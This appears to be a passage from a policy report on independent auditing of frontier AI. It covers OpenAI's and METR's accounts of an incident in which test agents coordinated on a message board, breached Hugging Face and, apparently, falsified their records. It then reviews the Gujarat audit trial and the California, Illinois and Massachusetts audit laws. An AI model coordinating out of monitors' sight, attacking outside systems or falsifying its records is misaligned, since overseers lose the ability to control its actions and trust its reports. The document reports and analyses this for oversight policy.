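OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that a team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

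OpenAI now requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. In August, OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

METR checked none of these changes, so its involvement isn't evidence that the new safeguards work. The fixes were outside its remit, and it hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's work informed the company's own analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings.

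METR thought the investigation set an "excellent precedent". A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* found OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require both for serious incidents. METR did get unusual access to raw records, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and decided what was confidential, which is a lot of control for the subject of an investigation.

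### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they were involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

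Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

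Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information was involved. In Korbak's case, both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI might have objected to how he talked to METR even if talking to METR was his job.

Either way, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. METR had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the records, and found many of them forthcoming. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who believe a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR may well say less to an investigator. Clear written rules about what staff can share with an assessor would help.

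METR and OpenAI are still working together. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

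## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field trial in Gujarat

OpenAI picked the four assessors it let into the company in November, and companies in most industries both pick and pay their auditors. The worry is that an auditor who wants repeat business will go easy on the client. The best evidence on whether this happens, and whether it can be fixed, comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

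### How a plant bought a clean report

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit. Each plant in the trial hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system was fairly strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board also punished polluters, and in the year before the trial it had the utilities cut off at about 10% of the plants.

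Plants went "auditor shopping", looking for an auditor who would give them a favorable report. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). The average price was around 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

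### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
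| Repeat checks | None as a rule | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges typically arrived about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. They were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for this work.

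To set auditors' pay by accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the college readings, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They then averaged the results for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

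Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system to show how inaccurate ordinary audit reports were. The regulator never saw the readings from these visits.

### Fewer false reports, and somewhat less pollution

For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors sometimes wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

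Across all pollutants, auditors' readings under the old system were 28.8 percentage points more likely than the colleges' to show a plant within the limit. The new system cut that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%, leaving roughly 5 points of false compliance. Auditors under the new system still reported too many plants just below the particle limit, 39% compared with the 14% that the colleges found.

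Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Plants in the new-system group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

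The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They faced the greatest risk of punishment after an honest report: the board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. An honest audit of an AI model may have much less effect if, as with CAISI's tests, nobody can act on the result without the developer's agreement.

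### Which part did the work?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from, say, nearly doubling the fee.

The auditors paid from a common pool were also assigned their clients, were paid more and might face a surprise check, so the trial alone doesn't prove that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what AI auditing can learn from other fields, summarizes the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them, which is correct but leaves out these other differences.

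The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at the new-system plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent repeat check made auditors more careful at their old-system plants.

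The researchers argue that each part of the reform works only in combination with the others. With a fixed fee alone, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. With repeat checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win clients, and with higher pay alone, auditors could take the extra money and remain lenient. I find this reasoning persuasive, but the trial didn't test it.

Gujarat then adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. But by 2019 the board hadn't introduced the on-site repeat checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which supported the trial. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. We therefore can't use the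 trial's 80% figure to judge how well Gujarat's current system works.

### What carries over to AI

The basic problem probably extends beyond Gujarat. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones, and they found similar patterns in credit ratings and supply-chain audits. More recently, Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reported that two-thirds of the auditors who had worked on a set of overstated carbon-credit projects missed the flaws. The researchers picked projects that others had already flagged, so this isn't the failure rate for carbon audits in general.

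Repeat checks transfer less well to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit to compare the readings with. In AI, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the criteria for passing or failing a test are often implicit, and organizations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. If two verifiers get different scores, one of them may simply have used a better harness. Repeat checks should be easier in AI in one respect, since a developer can keep a copy of the exact model that the first verifier tested, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

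A repeat check could still expose a verifier that invented a score or never ran the test, which was Gujarat's problem. In AI, a verifier is more likely to run an easy test honestly or give the developer the benefit of the doubt. Changing who pays might reduce that temptation, but it wouldn't fix an audit that measures the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do.

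The AI auditing market is also tiny. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Many of these groups specialize, so only one or two might be eligible for random assignment to a biology test.

There are also few clients. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A verifier that worked equally for five developers would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

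Finally, a verifier can lose access as well as money. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about losing future invitations. A central fund would not solve that problem unless the verifier also had a right of access.

### Four remedies and their problems

**Assignment by a regulator.** *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to auditors whom the developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) says that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it adds bureaucracy and that private auditors may get less access than a public body would. The main objection to assignment by a regulator is delay, which matters when a verifier has only a few weeks with a model. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by assigning verifiers to developers for a year or more, before any particular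 model is ready. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments wherever an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

Others think developers should still choose their own auditors. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private verifiers licensed by a government, and argues that competition between them "drives a race to the top". The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers would have a financial reason to keep their standards low.

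Gujarat poses a problem for Fathom's side, because its auditors were certified and competed on price and leniency. Fathom can reply that a good verifier would offer AI developers things they want, such as legal protection or insurance. But if every licensed verifier provides the same legal protection, a developer may as well choose the most lenient one, so verifiers' strictness depends heavily on how readily the government revokes their licenses.

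In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would manage the fund, because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust trouble.

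Paying verifiers from a shared fund may not be enough to make them independent of the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, so verifiers could end up depending on all the developers instead of one. The Gujarat trial doesn't settle this, because the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves. A compulsory levy run by a regulator would be safer.

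Fixed fees raise a separate problem if, as Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* argues, nobody can standardize the cost of complex audits in advance. Verra runs a carbon-credit registry and was defending its own system, but the point seems right for AI, where one investigation can need far more work than planned. A fund could instead pay agreed rates for the work done.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers, but think the evidence is too limited to recommend one. The Institute for Law and AI favors compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a risk could lose its own money. Koivula and Tlaie also like the idea of involving insurers, but warn that AI risks may be too global and systemic for this to work easily.

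Rotating verifiers may help because a new one may notice what the last one had stopped questioning. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But each change loses knowledge of the client, and METR needed three visits to OpenAI to discover that some agents had falsified their records. The evidence on whether compulsory rotation helps is mixed, and Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit. One compromise, which US law applies to financial audits, is to replace the person who leads the audit but keep the firm. That would also suit AI verification, which has so few firms.

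**Spot checks by a second verifier.** The main difficulty here is that there is no agreed answer to check against. As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues want verifiers to document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work, and suggest registering the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. A second verifier could then at least check whether the first followed its registered plan.

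Paying verifiers for accuracy would be harder to copy. A bonus for every danger found would encourage false alarms, so it might be better to penalize a verifier for missing a danger that a second verifier finds with the same access.

In a field this small, the two verifiers may be friends or hope to work together. Duflo and colleagues warn that even Gujarat's checkers might have begun colluding with auditors if the trial had run longer. A government institute such as AISI doesn't compete for the developers' business, so it could do the checking, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Another option is a board like the one that inspects the auditors of public companies in the US. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to that board's inspections did better work than other auditors.

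## California: deciding who may call themselves a verifier

Gujarat made polluting plants hire certified auditors. California is setting up a way to certify AI auditors but doesn't yet make any developer hire one. It does require disclosure under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer that changes its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

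Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident presents an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. About every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries matter because the public never sees some of the riskiest models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

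SB 53 requires much less regarding outside evaluators. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must disclose what part third-party evaluators played in assessing the catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) includes the words "if any" in its description of this requirement, so a developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. The safety framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the developer chooses that approach, and SB 53 sets no minimum for an evaluator's time or access.

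New York has a similar disclosure law, the RAISE Act, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### What remains unchecked

The California Legislature's *SB 53* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. But if a developer wrongly reported that its model gives beginners no meaningful help with a biological weapon, the Attorney General would need evidence that the statement was false. Unless an outsider had tested the model, most of that evidence would be inside the company. An employee could come forward, since SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. The public can do less because SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from the state's public records law.

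Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had convened. That report uses the tobacco industry to show why transparency alone isn't enough, and calls its approach "trust but verify".

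*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, is the most detailed guide to carrying out SB 53. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which rules would work. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

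Much of the verifying half is still undecided. Singer and colleagues list open questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The question about detail matters especially to auditors because most frameworks are vague. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom evidently had doubts about incident reporting too, and in September 2026 he asked officials to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like those developers had recently reported.

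### A title and a register

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on third-party AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates an official title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (enacted text in GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 813*). AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors will have to join (enacted text in CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*).

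| | SB 813: designation as an IVO | AB 1405: registration as an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Only those who want the title | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| What an applicant submits | Qualifications, evidence of meeting the state's criteria, and proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods | Business details, certifications, the laws it audits under, and a standard operating procedure |
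| Who judges competence | The state, before designation | The auditor, who must assign competent staff |
| Deadline in the law | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Register by January 1, 2029, with a ban on unregistered auditors from that date |

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) runs both schemes. Nine days after the signing, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved up the agency's deadlines to May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 1, 2027 for the register. The order did not change when the ban on unregistered auditors takes effect, so the register could be open for 13 months before auditors have to be on it.

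### Who qualifies, and how independent they have to be

Companies, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply to become IVOs. Since GovOps hasn't written the criteria, it isn't clear whether METR, for example, would qualify. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and isn't controlled by the company it assesses.

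An IVO can take money from that company at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat trial suggests this rule won't do much. A developer that dislikes an honest report can hire a more lenient IVO next time without breaking the rule. The market rate can also be too low to pay for proper work, as it was in Gujarat. Stan points out that SB 813 leaves open who pays for the computing power, which OpenAI supplied in METR's case.

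AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from auditing its own work. The auditor also can't take a client if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. It can't assign anyone to an audit who held a position of responsibility at the client, in the area under audit, within the past 12 months.

The rules are looser about jobs after the audit. Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. That would have been a serious restriction in a field with so few experts, but without it, auditors have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might later hire them. People change jobs often in this field. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, contributors had gone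 to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

### What verifiers report, and how they lose their status

Each year an IVO must send GovOps and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to its application, its funding or its policies on independence. It can redact sensitive details if it explains why. But it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. Legislators would have learned more under earlier versions of the bill, which, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required IVOs to report whether existing safeguards were adequate to deal with the risks.

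AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its client a report covering the audit's scope, results, suggested fixes, and any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. METR could tell the public about such gaps only because OpenAI let it. Requiring auditors to report them in every covered audit is a clear improvement, but AB 1405 doesn't require the client or the auditor to publish the report.

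SB 813 leaves GovOps to write the procedure for revoking an IVO's designation. The agency must consider failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. AB 1405 makes any violation grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

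Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who do so. Neither law sets up repeat checks like the ones in Gujarat, so GovOps will probably depend on complaints. It may not get many, since a developer has little reason to complain about an auditor who was too lenient.

### What counts as a "covered AI audit"

Under both laws, a covered AI audit is one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a much narrower definition from 2025, which covered only audits required by state statute. The register would have applied to few audits, because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. The enacted version includes voluntary audits.

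SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an audit of whether Anthropic had followed its framework would almost certainly count. A new test of what information a model can provide about pathogens probably wouldn't, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. If a developer promises in its framework to filter bioweapon questions, the filters are arguably a system it needs for compliance. A small group of security researchers paid by the developer to attack the filters might then have to register, even if they have never thought of themselves as auditors.

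SB 813's definition of an IVO is also awkward. It describes an IVO as an auditor that conducts covered audits, but a later clause lets an organization become an IVO without auditing compliance with state law. Lawmakers presumably wanted to admit specialist testers. GovOps can write regulations under AB 1405 and would do well to settle these cases before 2029.

### No developer has to use an IVO

SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI, although Fox-Sowell's article refers to "California's new audit requirements". AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers. Neither law gives an IVO a right to see a model or enter a building, so METR would still need a developer's permission even if it were designated as an IVO.

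As first designed, SB 813 would have made certification voluntary but offered developers protection in lawsuits as a strong incentive to seek it. The Attorney General would have approved private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the victim could still have won by proving otherwise.

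By January 2026 this protection was gone. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source, describes a version with a state AI safety commission instead. By mid-2026 the commission was to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for developers that wanted to go well beyond them. On August 24, lawmakers removed the commission and both sets of standards. Six days later the Senate gave the bill final approval by 37 votes to 0.

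The only legal protection left is one sentence about lawsuits. If a developer had an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can decide how much weight the audit deserves. This seems fairer to victims than the presumption, and it gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but it also gives them much less reason to buy an audit at all.

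### Should California certify verifiers before requiring audits?

The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework" and points out that independent evaluation was a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. The comparison is helpful, but public companies have to hire an auditor, and the auditor has detailed accounting rules to check them against. AI auditing lacks both the requirement and the rules.

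The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, criticizes the order of California's approach. It argues that lawmakers should decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine before they create official auditors. Otherwise, it says, the state may favor particular methods before anyone knows which ones work.

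This objection has some merit, since the qualifications an auditor needs depend on the job. But requiring audits before setting the criteria would be worse, because developers would have to compete for a very small pool of qualified people. Setting criteria a few years ahead gives universities and firms time to train more, although they may not do so without guaranteed customers.

The Alliance is more persuasive on competence, pointing out that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, a record of similar work, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. GovOps could add these requirements, but without them it could give an official-looking title to groups of very uneven quality. The law requires a notice that the state doesn't endorse any AI system, but this wouldn't help much because the doubt would be about the verifier. Strict criteria would have drawbacks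 too. Requiring years of formal auditing experience, for example, might exclude nonprofits like SecureBio and let in accounting firms that know far less about biology.

The Alliance also worries that companies will buy "voluntary" audits because they fear how a jury would view not having one. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards, but a plaintiff could still mention that a developer never had an audit. The Alliance is right that nobody is clearly responsible for deciding which standards count as "identified". It recommends risk management programs and impact assessments instead, but companies would carry these out themselves, so the public would again have to rely on the developer's word.

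### The problem of fifty different standards

The Alliance's broadest objection is that state schemes will fragment standards. Developers sell the same model across the United States and abroad, so if each state sets its own criteria for verifiers and tests, companies could pay for several audits that check much the same thing. The Alliance would rather have international bodies set the standards, and notes that one committee has already published more than 20 related to AI. SB 813 directs GovOps to align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable", which the Alliance considers too weak.

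SB 813 addresses some of this by telling GovOps to avoid duplication where it can, including by accepting reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements. A developer might then use one audit in several states. The Alliance doesn't name an international standard that sets out how to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk, and waiting for one could take several generations of models. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

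For now, the best reply is that the scheme is voluntary. A developer that finds California's criteria eccentric can simply ignore IVOs.

That may not last. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Lawmakers had removed state-written standards from SB 813 less than three months earlier. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

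If California makes its standards compulsory, the objection about fragmentation becomes much more serious, particularly because Illinois already requires yearly audits. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". States could still add different rules on top of a national floor, so companies that want a single standard would probably still object. GovOps has until May to decide who is fit to be an IVO, and lawmakers may not have settled the role of IVOs by then.

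## Illinois and Massachusetts: a yearly compliance audit or a risk test every four months

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year but creates no system for approving auditors. California, by contrast, plans to approve AI auditors before any developer has to hire one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an audit.

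Less than three weeks later, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would add a more demanding requirement, an outside evaluation of the risks themselves at least every 120 days. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Only "large" developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as two such developers.

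A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also covers the reports that accompany new models and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well. The ban could strengthen the audit, because an auditor who took it seriously would have to check whether the developer's public safety claims were true. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake usually wouldn't violate it.

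The Illinois audit doesn't clearly cover reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 72 hours, because those reports come under a different section of the Act. This looks like an oversight, since the Act lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule instead only if that rule requires outside audits of incident reporting.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. METR had no such right at OpenAI. The developer can still require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave without notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves and has no procedure for settling disputes over which materials are necessary.

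Under the Illinois Act, neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Unlike California's AB 1405, the Act doesn't expressly stop auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or a department they recently ran, though the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest. Illinois charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and lawmakers could have used a similar charge to pay auditors from a common pool.

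### What the public gets to read

The lead auditor signs the audit report, which must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but generally has to explain what kind of material it removed and why. OpenAI's terms for METR allowed much broader redactions. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests,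 but doesn't clearly give them the right to obtain one.

Only the Attorney General can sue. A developer that skips its audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. A published finding that the company broke its commitments would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

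The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after that. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time for the field to build expertise. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

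### What Massachusetts would add

The Massachusetts provision is Section 164 of a long economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's first version, *Senate No. 3178*, had disclosure rules like California's and a commission to study whether outside audits were feasible, with a report due by March 2027. An amendment from Senator Rush, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), deleted the commission and required the audits immediately, along with the evaluations. The Senate adopted the amendment, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*. The deleted study might have shown how many qualified evaluators exist.

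The trigger in Massachusetts is the same as in Illinois: more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The yearly compliance audit is also nearly word for word the same. The evaluation is a separate duty from the audit.

| | Compliance audit in Illinois | Independent evaluation in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework and the disclosure rules? | How serious is each type of catastrophic risk, and is the developer's own account of it right? |
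| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | The same, plus the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions |
| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator |
| Penalty for skipping it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None that the bill clearly states |

Developers would first have to publish their own risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover their released models and any much more capable ones they use internally. It would have to give enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion", which most current reports don't do.

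The evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, including any added danger from models that can automate AI research. It would review the developer's risk report, judge whether the redactions were appropriate, and state whether it disagreed with any claim. This is an adequacy assessment, like METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. The bill doesn't explicitly require the evaluator to run new tests. An evaluator with access to the models could hardly justify relying on documents alone, but the attorney general's standards should explicitly require testing.

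Massachusetts has stricter rules on independence than Illinois. An evaluator can have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. Before starting, it must certify this to the attorney general and disclose how the work is funded and any recent engagements with the company. METR, for example, would have had to disclose its free OpenAI credits. The developer can pay the evaluator at market rates only if the attorney general hasn't arranged another source of money, such as a pooled fund. Without such funding, an evaluator with only a few clients may struggle to show that it isn't financially dependent on one of them.

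The attorney general would also write standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and help new organizations enter the field. An optional rating system could reward evaluators for a record of finding real problems, which is the closest either state comes to Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. However, developers would be among those giving feedback for the ratings, and they might give strict evaluators worse feedback.

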